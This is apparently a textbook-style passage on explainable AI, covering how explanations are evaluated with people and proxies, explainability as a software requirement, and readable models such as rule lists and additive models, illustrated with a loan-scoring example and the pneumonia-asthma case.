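The three kinds of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose differ in how close they come to real use. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task, or part of it. The lender could put known clerical errors into some test files and give half of its officers explanations along with the scores. If those officers send more of the faulty files to a manager than the others do, but no more of the sound ones, the explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also compare these explanations with ones written by people. The experiment wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example illustrates, or that they would help applicants. It also wouldn't show whether the refusals were right, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

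A *human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task, which lay people can often do. The lender could recruit volunteers online, show them a few past decisions with explanations, and have them predict the rest. This is cheaper and allows more participants, but it wouldn't show how a busy officer uses an explanation with a customer waiting. With only eight possible applicants, the lender would also have to hold some back so that volunteers couldn't memorise the answers. Another option is to show people pairs of explanations and ask which is better, though on its own that measures plausibility.

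A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in measure, or proxy. For example, the lender could count the features an explanation mentions and the decisions it predicts correctly. "We refuse everyone with both problems" mentions two features and gets all eight decisions right. "We refuse everyone with a missed payment" mentions one and gets six right. "We approve everyone" mentions none and also gets six right. These numbers don't show whether anybody understands the explanation, or how many features are too many for an applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore prefer proxies that experiments with people have already justified, though they make exceptions for immature methods and for cases where such experiments would be unethical.

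### Simulation tests

Many human-grounded experiments test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. In *forward simulation*, they predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test in four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
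3. They return to the same examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The gain between the two rounds of predictions measures the effect of the explanations. Some of that gain could come from studying the examples twice, and a comparison group that never sees explanations would reveal this. Participants must also predict the model's mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and gives the correct answers will match it 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent this.

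In Hase and Bansal's *counterfactual simulation* test, participants see an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predict what the model will do with the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a harder version, in which people say what must change to get a desired output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the before-and-after design to models that answer questions about a text. The altered input is a different question about the same text.

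This kind of test can uncover gaps in a true explanation. Suppose participants read that the lender refused the applicant because of "high debt and a missed payment", and are then asked whether it would still refuse if the applicant paid off the debt. They have to guess, because the explanation leaves unclear whether either problem alone is enough for a refusal. If the lender adds that neither alone would have been enough, participants can work out that it would not refuse.

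### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a test on people. That count is almost certainly too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

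Other counts of user studies are higher. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims of faithfulness tests in 56%. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five of 300 papers included an evaluation with users. The share of papers with user studies at leading conferences is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. It may be higher in research on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out.

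Some of the existing tests are poor. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers didn't report the number of participants, and that many evaluations asked people little more than whether something was explainable. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use these methods at work, and 44% said that one challenge was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

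### Whether proxies agree with results from people

The shortage of user studies would matter less if proxies predicted their results. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested one proxy, faithfulness, with 200 participants. Each saw curves with a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what an AI had used to classify the curve as A or B. There was no real AI, and the researchers set each curve's class by adding a peak or a valley. They therefore knew exactly which stretch mattered and could move the highlighting off it by a set amount. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

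| Overlap of highlighting with the right stretch | Correct predictions without feedback | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse with explanations that were 70% faithful than with fully faithful ones. Raising faithfulness from 55% to 70% would look like real progress on a proxy measure, but it made no meaningful difference to their performance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants stayed close to guessing, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have detected the bad explanations.

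Proxies do no better at predicting what people like. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common proxies with the ratings 167 people gave to 85 explanations of what would have changed a model's prediction. Across all the explanations, only one proxy correlated significantly with overall ratings, and only modestly (0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People preferred fewer changes when the model classified mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations when it predicted obesity levels. The study was too small to detect moderate correlations within each dataset. It also measured perceived quality, so a proxy that failed here could still be a good guide to whether an explanation helps people understand.

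Researchers have also tried replacing the people with language models. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads an explanation, studies some of another model's predictions and then tries to predict new ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these simulated users can score well without the explanations. On several datasets, they matched more than 70% of the predictions when given only the task and the names of the possible answers. The explanations usually added little to their scores. A language model in the loan experiment could likewise guess, without an explanation, that lenders dislike missed payments.

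*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then tested a dummy explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat all the real explanation methods they compared it with, even though it contained nothing about how the model makes its predictions.

Simulated users have worked better when researchers built them for one specific task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports on three such tasks, in which the simulated users did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't. A lender with twenty candidate explanations could use this method to narrow them to two or three, then test those with its loan officers.

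## Explainability as a non-functional requirement

Testing explanations on loan officers takes time and money, so a lender might ask why its system should explain its decisions if they are already good. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the best-known answer, which is that the need for explanations comes from gaps in how people have specified a problem. Software engineers have since tried to turn that need into requirements that developers can meet and testers can check.

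### The argument from incomplete specifications

People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They want it to be safe and not to discriminate, but nobody can write such goals down completely. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a carmaker might not be able to list every test a partly self-driving car should pass, and a lender might not be able to list every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. People then fall back on explanations. The argument can be set out in four steps:

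1. Some important goals, such as safety and fairness, can't be fully specified or tested.
2. People can often recognise reasoning that conflicts with such a goal, even if they couldn't have listed every possible conflict beforehand.
3. An explanation shows people the system's reasoning.
4. Therefore, an explanation lets people check a system against goals that nobody has fully specified.

Suppose a regulator worries that "steady job" is a proxy for disability. Testing the lender's decisions would not reveal a problem, because at the current threshold of 50 points a steady job never changes a decision. But the formula gives 20 points for a steady job. If the lender raised its threshold to 60, it would approve applicants with high debt and a steady job (70 points) and refuse those with high debt and no steady job (50 points), as long as neither had missed a payment. A regulator who reads the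 formula can see this risk, even though nobody had thought to test for it.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. A lender with few past borrowers can work out how imprecise its estimate of the default rate is, but it can't do the same for a problem with its records that nobody has thought of.

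Safety and ethics are two of five areas where Doshi-Velez and Kim find such gaps. Another is science, where people want knowledge but can't fully define what counts as knowledge. A system may also have the wrong objective, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate predictions, may conflict, and people may have to settle the conflict case by case.

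The third step of the argument rests on the unstated assumption that the explanation is faithful and that people understand it. Suppose the lender tells the regulator only that it refuses everyone with both high debt and a missed payment. The system doesn't compute the score that way, so the regulator would miss the 20 points. If the lender supplies the formula instead, a hurried regulator might misread it and conclude that the lender rejects people for lacking a steady job. In both cases the regulator has an explanation but misunderstands the role of employment.

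This condition is easy to meet for a five-parameter formula but much harder for a large neural network. Such networks are also among the systems that people can least fully specify or test. The argument is therefore a strong reason to want explanations of these networks, but it does not guarantee that the available explanations will be adequate.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system doesn't need explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust the results. Their examples are programs that choose advertisements, sort post by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding. People can die if a collision-avoidance system fails, so high stakes alone don't make explanations necessary.

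The ethicist Alex John London made a broader objection in 2019, arguing that medicine often relies on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. For London, careful testing is what matters. Insisting on explanations can do harm if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model, because a model that misses more cases leaves more patients untreated. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) advises doctors against straightforward uses of black-box AI, but calls London's point about unexplained treatments the best objection to that advice.

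*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, collects replies to London. One reply is that doctors who prescribe lithium at least know which factors they are weighing, and might decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the clinical trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can do the same with a black box by checking whether its training data included patients like theirs.

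Another reply is that drug trial results carry over to new places better than AI trial results. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but it couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen see this as a problem with the algorithm and its training data, which developers can expose by disclosing how they built the model. They add that a model can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong.

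In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough testing should be standard and that whether a tool also needs explanations depends on what it does. A program that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may not need them, while one that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to evaluate its reasons. Trials are also slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors see in practice. An explanation could help developers discard a medically implausible model before they start a trial. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison of AI with drugs, noting that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, partly because the operators need to know how the machines can fail.

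London's case is strong where people agree on the outcome and can measure it, as they often can with a drug. But in those cases the specification has no important gap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim already exempt well-tested systems of that kind. The disagreement is over how many medical AI systems meet those conditions. Systems that help to allocate medical resources may not. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that a fair procedure for allocating them requires explainability as well as accuracy.

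London's argument also fits lending poorly. The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and no trial can show that its rule is fair until somebody decides how to measure fairness. Blackman and Veerapen found neither a consensus in the medical literature nor a trend towards one. They think the literature makes a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every unexplained tool a doctor might consult.

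### Why checking reasons is weaker than verification

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that people can "verify" whether a system's explained reasoning is sound. They use the word more loosely than engineers, who verify a system against a stated specification. For example, a tester can fully check the claim that a steady job never changes the lender's decision. The eight possible applicants form four pairs who differ only in whether they have a steady job, so the tester can compare the two decisions in each pair and find that they always match. Anyone who repeats the test will get the same result.

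A regulator who reads the formula to see whether it is fair has no such list to work through, and another regulator might read the same formula and disagree. Even if neither finds a problem, the formula could still be unfair. An explanation of a single refusal provides even less assurance, because it may not show how the lender treats anyone else. In both cases, the regulator's conclusion also depends on how good the explanation is.

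Checking the reasons in an explanation can uncover problems nobody has specified, which helps people find out what to verify. Once the regulator has noticed the 20 points, the lender can add a requirement that the score not depend on having a steady job. A tester can verify that requirement, and the current formula would fail it.

### Definitions with a stated audience

In the late 2010s, researchers in *requirements engineering*, the branch of software engineering that determines and documents what a system should do, began studying what developers need to build to provide explanations. At a seminar in Germany in January 2019, participants noticed that they were using the word "explainability" in different ways. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports that a working group concluded that a system can be explainable only with respect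 to certain aspects and for certain groups.

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), two members of that group, developed the idea in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. In their example, a car's navigation system receives a traffic message about an accident on the motorway ahead, so it directs the driver off before the accident and back on at the next opportunity. The message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but an accident symbol on the map, which represents the same information, would serve most drivers better.

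Under their definition, a representation of some information explains something to a target group if and only if any representative member who processes it comes to understand that thing. A system is explainable to the group if there is a means of producing such a representation. The means can be the system itself, another program or a person, such as an engineer who writes a manual. Because only representative members count, a map can still explain a route to drivers even if one of them can't read maps.

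This definition includes the condition that Doshi-Velez and Kim assume without stating. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" only for what is true, so a made-up story can't be a faithful explanation, however convincing. They also require real understanding, not a feeling of it, and warn that understanding is hard to measure. For example, an engineer who is given the fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong.

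The definition in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, by Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), also includes a context and the aspect of the matter that people want to understand. A loan applicant may want to know which facts led to a refusal, or whether the lender applied its rule correctly. A 20-minute explanation might work at home but not at a busy counter. In the long term, Köhl and colleagues want a standard process for certifying that a system is explainable.

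Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) proposed a similar definition in *Exploring Explainability*. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can enable A to understand X in that context by giving A information I. In the loan example, the variables could have these values:

| Variable | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
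| S | The system | The lender's scoring system |
| X | The aspect to explain | Why it refused this application |
| A | The addressee | The refused applicant |
| C | The context | At home, deciding whether to apply again |
| E | The explainer | The loan officer, who writes a letter |
| I | The information | "You have high debt and a recent missed payment. With only one of these problems, you would have got the loan." |

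The system is explainable in this respect if the letter enables the applicant to understand the refusal, but it may not be explainable in other respects. A regulator who asks whether employment is a proxy for disability would get no help from the letter, and might need the formula and the lender's past records. X could also be a system's accuracy, its intentions or what it knows about the user. Chazette and colleagues see an advantage in defining explainability through understanding, because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests.

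### From producing understanding to contributing to it

Under these definitions, an explanation has to succeed completely. Suppose the officer tells the applicant only that the problems were high debt and a missed payment. The applicant asks whether paying off the debt would have been enough, and the officer says yes. If the first answer didn't make the applicant understand the refusal, it wasn't an explanation by Bohlender and Köhl's standard, even though it was true and useful.

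Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger proposed a weaker condition in *In Terms of Explainability* (August 2026), following Chazette's wording. An explanation needs only to *contribute* to understanding, in a given context and for a stated goal. They argue that a single piece of information is rarely enough, because explaining is a social process in which people exchange information until they are satisfied. This fits Miller's finding that people explain things in conversation.

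Leue and colleagues also separate the system that explains from the system it explains, and allow the two to operate in different contexts. In their example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him the machine was being cleaned. The distinction matters when a lender changes its formula between a refusal in March and a complaint in June, because the officer needs the March formula to explain the refusal.

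The weaker condition creates a new problem, because almost any true remark might meet it. The lender could tell the applicant that the score depends on three facts and call that an explanation. Leue and colleagues also require the information to be "provably correct" and to contribute measurably to understanding. They consider an explanation correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context, though they acknowledge that a completely correct model of the context is a problem.

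Requiring a measurable contribution is sensible, but requiring proof is too strict for a definition. The lender's table makes it easy to prove that the applicant would have got the loan with only one of the two problems. For a large neural network, hardly any statement that an applicant could follow could be proved, so rough but useful accounts would no longer count as explanations. It would be better to treat accuracy as a separate requirement with a stated margin of error, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's call to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

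### Five classes of stakeholder

The addressee in these definitions could be almost anyone, so developers need a way to decide whose understanding matters. Langer and colleagues (2021), whose scheme Chazette and colleagues adopt, distinguish five classes of stakeholder. *Users* work with the system's outputs, as the loan officer does. *Affected parties*, such as the applicant, are subject to its decisions. *Developers* design and build the system. *Deployers* decide where to use it, like a manager who introduces the scoring system at the lender's branches. *Regulators* set the legal and ethical rules and act as watchdogs.

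Distinguishing the classes is useful because their interests can conflict. An applicant may want every detail of the formula, while the deployer wants to keep it from competitors. The officer may want a one-line reason that is quick to read out, but the regulator would need more. A requirement that names no class leaves developers to settle these conflicts, and they may well choose the explanations they themselves would find useful.

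### What explanations do to other qualities

Explanations can also interfere with other qualities people want from a system. Chazette and colleagues searched the literature to find out how, collecting 104 papers by hand and another 125 by following citations. They discussed their findings at two workshops. At one, six philosophers and psychologists helped settle the definition of explainability. At the other, seven participants, mostly academics in requirements engineering, considered its effects on other qualities. These seven had already judged the effects in invented scenarios, without seeing what the literature said.

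The result is a catalogue of 57 qualities. If an effect counts when it appears in either the literature or the workshop's judgements, 36 qualities only gain from explainability, 7 only suffer and 14 do both:

| Effect of explainability | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Only gain (36) | Among them accountability, auditability, compliance, debugging, fairness, persuasiveness, reliability, robustness, testability, trustworthiness, user control and verifiability |
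| Only suffer (7) | Adaptability, complexity, development cost, efficiency, extensibility, real-time capability and trade secrets |
| Gain and suffer (14) | Accuracy, confidence in the system, maintainability, performance, portability, privacy, safety, security, stakeholder trust, understandability, usability, user effectiveness, user efficiency and user experience |

Most of the purely negative effects arise because explanations require extra software. In an example from Chazette and colleagues, developers may have to update the explanation module as well as the main program when lending regulations change. Explanations also take computing power and time, which matters in a system that has to react immediately.

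The mixed effects often arise because explanations disclose information, which can help one person and harm another. Explanations can improve privacy by revealing that a feature is correlated with sensitive information, so that developers can remove it, but they can also expose sensitive information themselves. They can help users understand a system's security mechanisms, but they can also help attackers get around them. The refused applicant might use the letter to correct a clerical error, while somebody else might use it to work out which debts to hide.

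According to the literature, explanations help developers build safer systems and meet safety standards. Safety is in the mixed group only because the experts at the workshop added a negative effect. Chazette and colleagues mention the risk that explanations distract users in critical situations.

According to the catalogue, explanations can increase trust in a system, but that trust is unjustified if the system is untrustworthy, and a bad explanation can reduce trust even in a good system. The catalogue lists trustworthiness separately, as a quality that explanations only improve, because they can help people identify whether a system is safe and complies with the law.

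The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as a tally of gains and losses. It records which effects can occur, not how large or likely they are, so its 36 gains don't necessarily outweigh its 7 losses. Some gains may not be good for the user. Persuasiveness, for instance, includes making people more likely to follow a system's recommendations, which is harmful when the recommendations are wrong. Chazette and Schneider had similarly described explanations as a double-edged sword for software quality, based on a survey of 107 end users.

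### Turning "shall be explainable" into a test

"The system shall be explainable" is useless to a tester because it doesn't specify an audience, an aspect, a context, or how to tell whether the system has passed. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) offer help with writing such requirements in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They gathered possible properties of a good requirement from published work and interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners which were most useful.

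Their guideline lists ten properties of a good requirement. Several concern plain writing, such as clarity, readability and the use of defined terms, while others concern content. A *complete* requirement states who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result. A *singular* one covers only one thing, and a *verifiable* one includes a checkable criterion, such as a time or a percentage.

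To apply this to the loan example, the lender first has to choose an audience and an aspect, here the refused applicant and the reason for the refusal. It also needs a term for the facts that belong in the letter. Let a *deciding fact* be a fact in the application that, if it alone were different, would turn the refusal into an approval. The vague sentence could then become four requirements:

1. When the system refuses an application, the refusal letter shall list every deciding fact.
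2. The refusal letter shall list only deciding facts.
3. The lender shall send the letter within two working days of the refusal.
4. After reading the letter for up to five minutes, at least 32 of 40 recent loan applicants shall correctly predict the lender's decision on the same application with one fact changed.

The first two requirements concern faithfulness to the lender's decisions. A tester can check them completely, because the lender refuses only two of the eight possible applicants. Both are refused because they have high debt and a missed payment, so a letter that gives the lack of a steady job as the reason would fail. The fourth requirement concerns understanding, and a letter that passes the first two can still fail it. If the letter lists only "high debt and a missed payment", readers may not realise that fixing either problem would be enough for approval.

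If the changed fact in the fourth test were always the debt, readers who guessed "approve" every time would get a perfect score. The lender should therefore change the debt for some readers and the steady job for others, since losing the job would leave the decision at "refuse". The lender and its stakeholders have to choose the pass mark of 32 themselves, because no guideline can supply it.

A larger model would expose a flaw in the definition of a deciding fact. If an applicant had two problems, either of which was enough for a refusal, changing just one would not alter the decision, so no fact would count as deciding and the letter would list nothing. The team would have to extend the definition to combinations of facts. Such a gap is at least easier to find in a precise requirement than in "the system shall be explainable".

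Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of their guideline, although the practitioners ranked it highly, because nobody can tell from a requirement's wording whether it matches what people need. All four requirements could be well written and still miss the applicant's main concern, which might be how to dispute a missed payment on file. Asking people what they want explained doesn't fully solve this, because they may say yes to an explanation without thinking about its drawbacks, which Obaidi and colleagues describe as a "why-not mentality".

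People may also want explanations of things other than decisions. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Obaidi et al., 2024) sorted the explanation needs that 84 people described in a survey, and found that the most common concerned how to interact with the software and how it behaves. For example, a loan officer might have more trouble with a confusing form than with the score.

Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, and their average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Because everyone used the tool second, practice may account for some of the improvement. Eighteen developers later rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality between the two methods.

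One of the tool's weakest drafts called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to tell whether the explanations had worked. Another required error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list, which needs a correct program rather than an explanation.

### Whether explainability is functional after all

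In *Towards explainability as a functional requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) consider the views of lawyers, end users and machine learning engineers. They argue that explainability is an essential functional requirement, contrary to the usual classification. The refusal letter seems to support them, since listing the deciding facts is something the system does, just like computing a score.

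But the requirement that 32 of 40 readers understand the letter sets a standard for how well the letter works, and no single function of the software can guarantee that result. As in Glinz's example of customer data, one need can produce both kinds of requirement, depending on the wording. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes the general process, in which engineers translate an abstract quality into concrete functions and then evaluate how those functions affect quality. In one of its examples, the goal of a comfortable home becomes a system that dims the lights when the user is tired.

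The label can still influence what a team does. If developers treat explainability only as a function, they can add a "Why?" button and consider the job finished, whether or not anybody understands the answers. They may never get to it if they treat it only as a quality. Chazette and Schneider found that development teams rarely address quality requirements, because they seem complex and projects have limited resources. The lender would do best to write both kinds of requirement and make its developers responsible for both the letter and the results of the reading test.

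## Models simple enough to be read directly

The lender can write an accurate refusal letter because its developer can read the model. A lender with more data could still do this by training only models that people can read. Common choices are point scores, decision trees, rule lists and additive models.

### Point scores, trees and rule lists

A *point score*, or sparse linear score, adds up a few whole numbers. "Sparse" means that most available features get no points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-term example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Having two or more prior arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. A table converts the total into a probability, such as 26.9% for 0 points and 73.1% for 2. Readers can see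 how much each fact counts and do the sum on paper.

A decision tree shows which tests decided a case and which were never reached. A tree for the lender would test for high debt and then, only if the debt is high, for a missed payment. It would refuse applicants with both. Employment doesn't appear in the tree, so a reader can see immediately that it has no effect on the decision. Working that out from the formula takes longer.

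A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. A program called CORELS learned this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
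4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman with the same record, and can object to that. Rules further down are a little harder to read, because they apply only to people whom no earlier rule covers.

To find a model like this, a program looks for the smallest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

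where λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to make the model one unit smaller. Suppose the lender wants a tree that reproduces its eight decisions, and measures size by the number of endings. "Approve everyone" has one ending and gets two of the eight cases wrong, so it costs 0.25 + λ. The two-question tree has three endings and no errors, so it costs 3λ. The program therefore prefers the larger tree if λ is below 0.125. With more features the number of candidates explodes, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

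### Additive models

A *generalised additive model* gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

g(y) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the features, y is the prediction and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where the features' contributions can be added. When y is a probability, g(y) is usually the logarithm of the odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Most versions also include a constant. A reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, the age at which a risk starts to rise.

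In such a model, a missed payment must change the score by the same amount for everyone. In the lender's formula, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for applicants without high debt and by 40 for those with it, so no choice of curves can reproduce the scores. The closest additive fit is 67.5 + 20a − 25b − 25c. It gives 42.5 points to applicants who have no steady job and either a missed payment or high debt, but not both, so a lender using it would refuse people whom the original formula approves.

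Adding a term that depends on both features, here −30bc, fixes this. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues automate this step. Their program first fits the best purely additive model, then searches its remaining errors for pairs of features that would explain them, and adds the most useful pairs. People can still read each pair as a heat map. Combinations of many features are harder to show, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where such combinations dominate.

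### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues recount. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

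Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's aim was to decide which patients needed to be in hospital. If a model rated asthmatics as low-risk, they could be sent home without the care that had kept them alive.

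The researchers were certain that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. It made the same association for asthma, but somebody could find the weight and change it.

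Testing the networks on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care. The rule would have made the predictions more accurate, and it was a mistake only because of how the hospitals wanted to use them. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the later additive model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

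Caruana and colleagues built that model from one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. They explain that an expert can delete the asthma term, which doesn't bias the model's average prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risks for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers on the earlier project hadn't noticed. The heart-rate graph showed that the dataset had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because the records used 0 for any normal rate.

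Interpreting a readable model still requires knowledge of the subject. Everybody involved knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. But when the age graph showed risk jumping at 67 and again at 86, Caruana and colleagues could only guess whether the causes were retirement, doctors' attitudes or chance. They warn against interpreting any of the graphs as causal, because a curve can change when a developer adds or removes other features.

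Newer records contain similarly misleading patterns. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, examined intensive-care data spanning three decades. Patients with extremely high blood sodium had a lower risk of death than those with mildly raised levels, probably because doctors treat the extreme cases more aggressively. In the 1980s pneumonia data, asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and this kind of effect appeared in every type of model the researchers used. A black box trained on such records would therefore be likely to learn it too, but would have no graph in which people could see it.

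### Rudin's argument

Rudin goes further than Caruana and colleagues and argues that people should stop using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions if a readable model will do. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box.
2. If an explanation is sometimes wrong, people can't know whether to trust it in the case in front of them.
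3. On tables of meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
4. When the stakes are high, a flawed or overcomplicated model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
5. Therefore, high-stakes decisions should use readable models where possible.

Explanations that are themselves simplified models can mislead even when their predictions are good. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret, to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, and suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

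But an explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. The lender's letter says the applicant would have got the loan with only one of the two problems, which is exactly true. An auditor could confirm this by running the formula again with one fact changed, even if the formula were a black box. The first premise is therefore a good reason to distrust approximations, but it doesn't show that every explanation of a black box is wrong.

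The third premise matters because if readable models were clearly less accurate, a hospital could reasonably prefer a black box that saves more patients, as London argued. Rudin's main example is again COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. The three rules from CORELS have similar error rates on the Florida data and leave less room for typing mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

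### The set of equally accurate models

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small margin that the developer chooses. A limited amount of data rarely singles out one model. If many different models fit it about equally well, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple.

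The loan example has such a set. The original formula, the small neural network that computes it and the two-question tree all make the same eight decisions. So does a new score, 100 − 30b − 30c, with the same pass mark of 50. It gives applicants 100 points if they have neither problem, 70 if they have one and 40 if they have both. This score doesn't need an interaction term because it only has to reproduce the decisions, not the original scores.

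Nothing guarantees that a particular dataset has a large Rashomon set or that a program can find the simple models in it. A large set also limits what anyone can learn from reading one model. A steady job is worth 20 points in the lender's formula and nothing in the new score, although both produce the same decisions. Either would give an applicant an accurate account of how the lender decides, but the lender would need other evidence to find out whether a steady job makes people more likely to repay.

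### How much accuracy readable models cost

DARPA's programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and its call for proposals illustrated this with a chart. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no scale. Caruana and colleagues provide actual numbers for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days:

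| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
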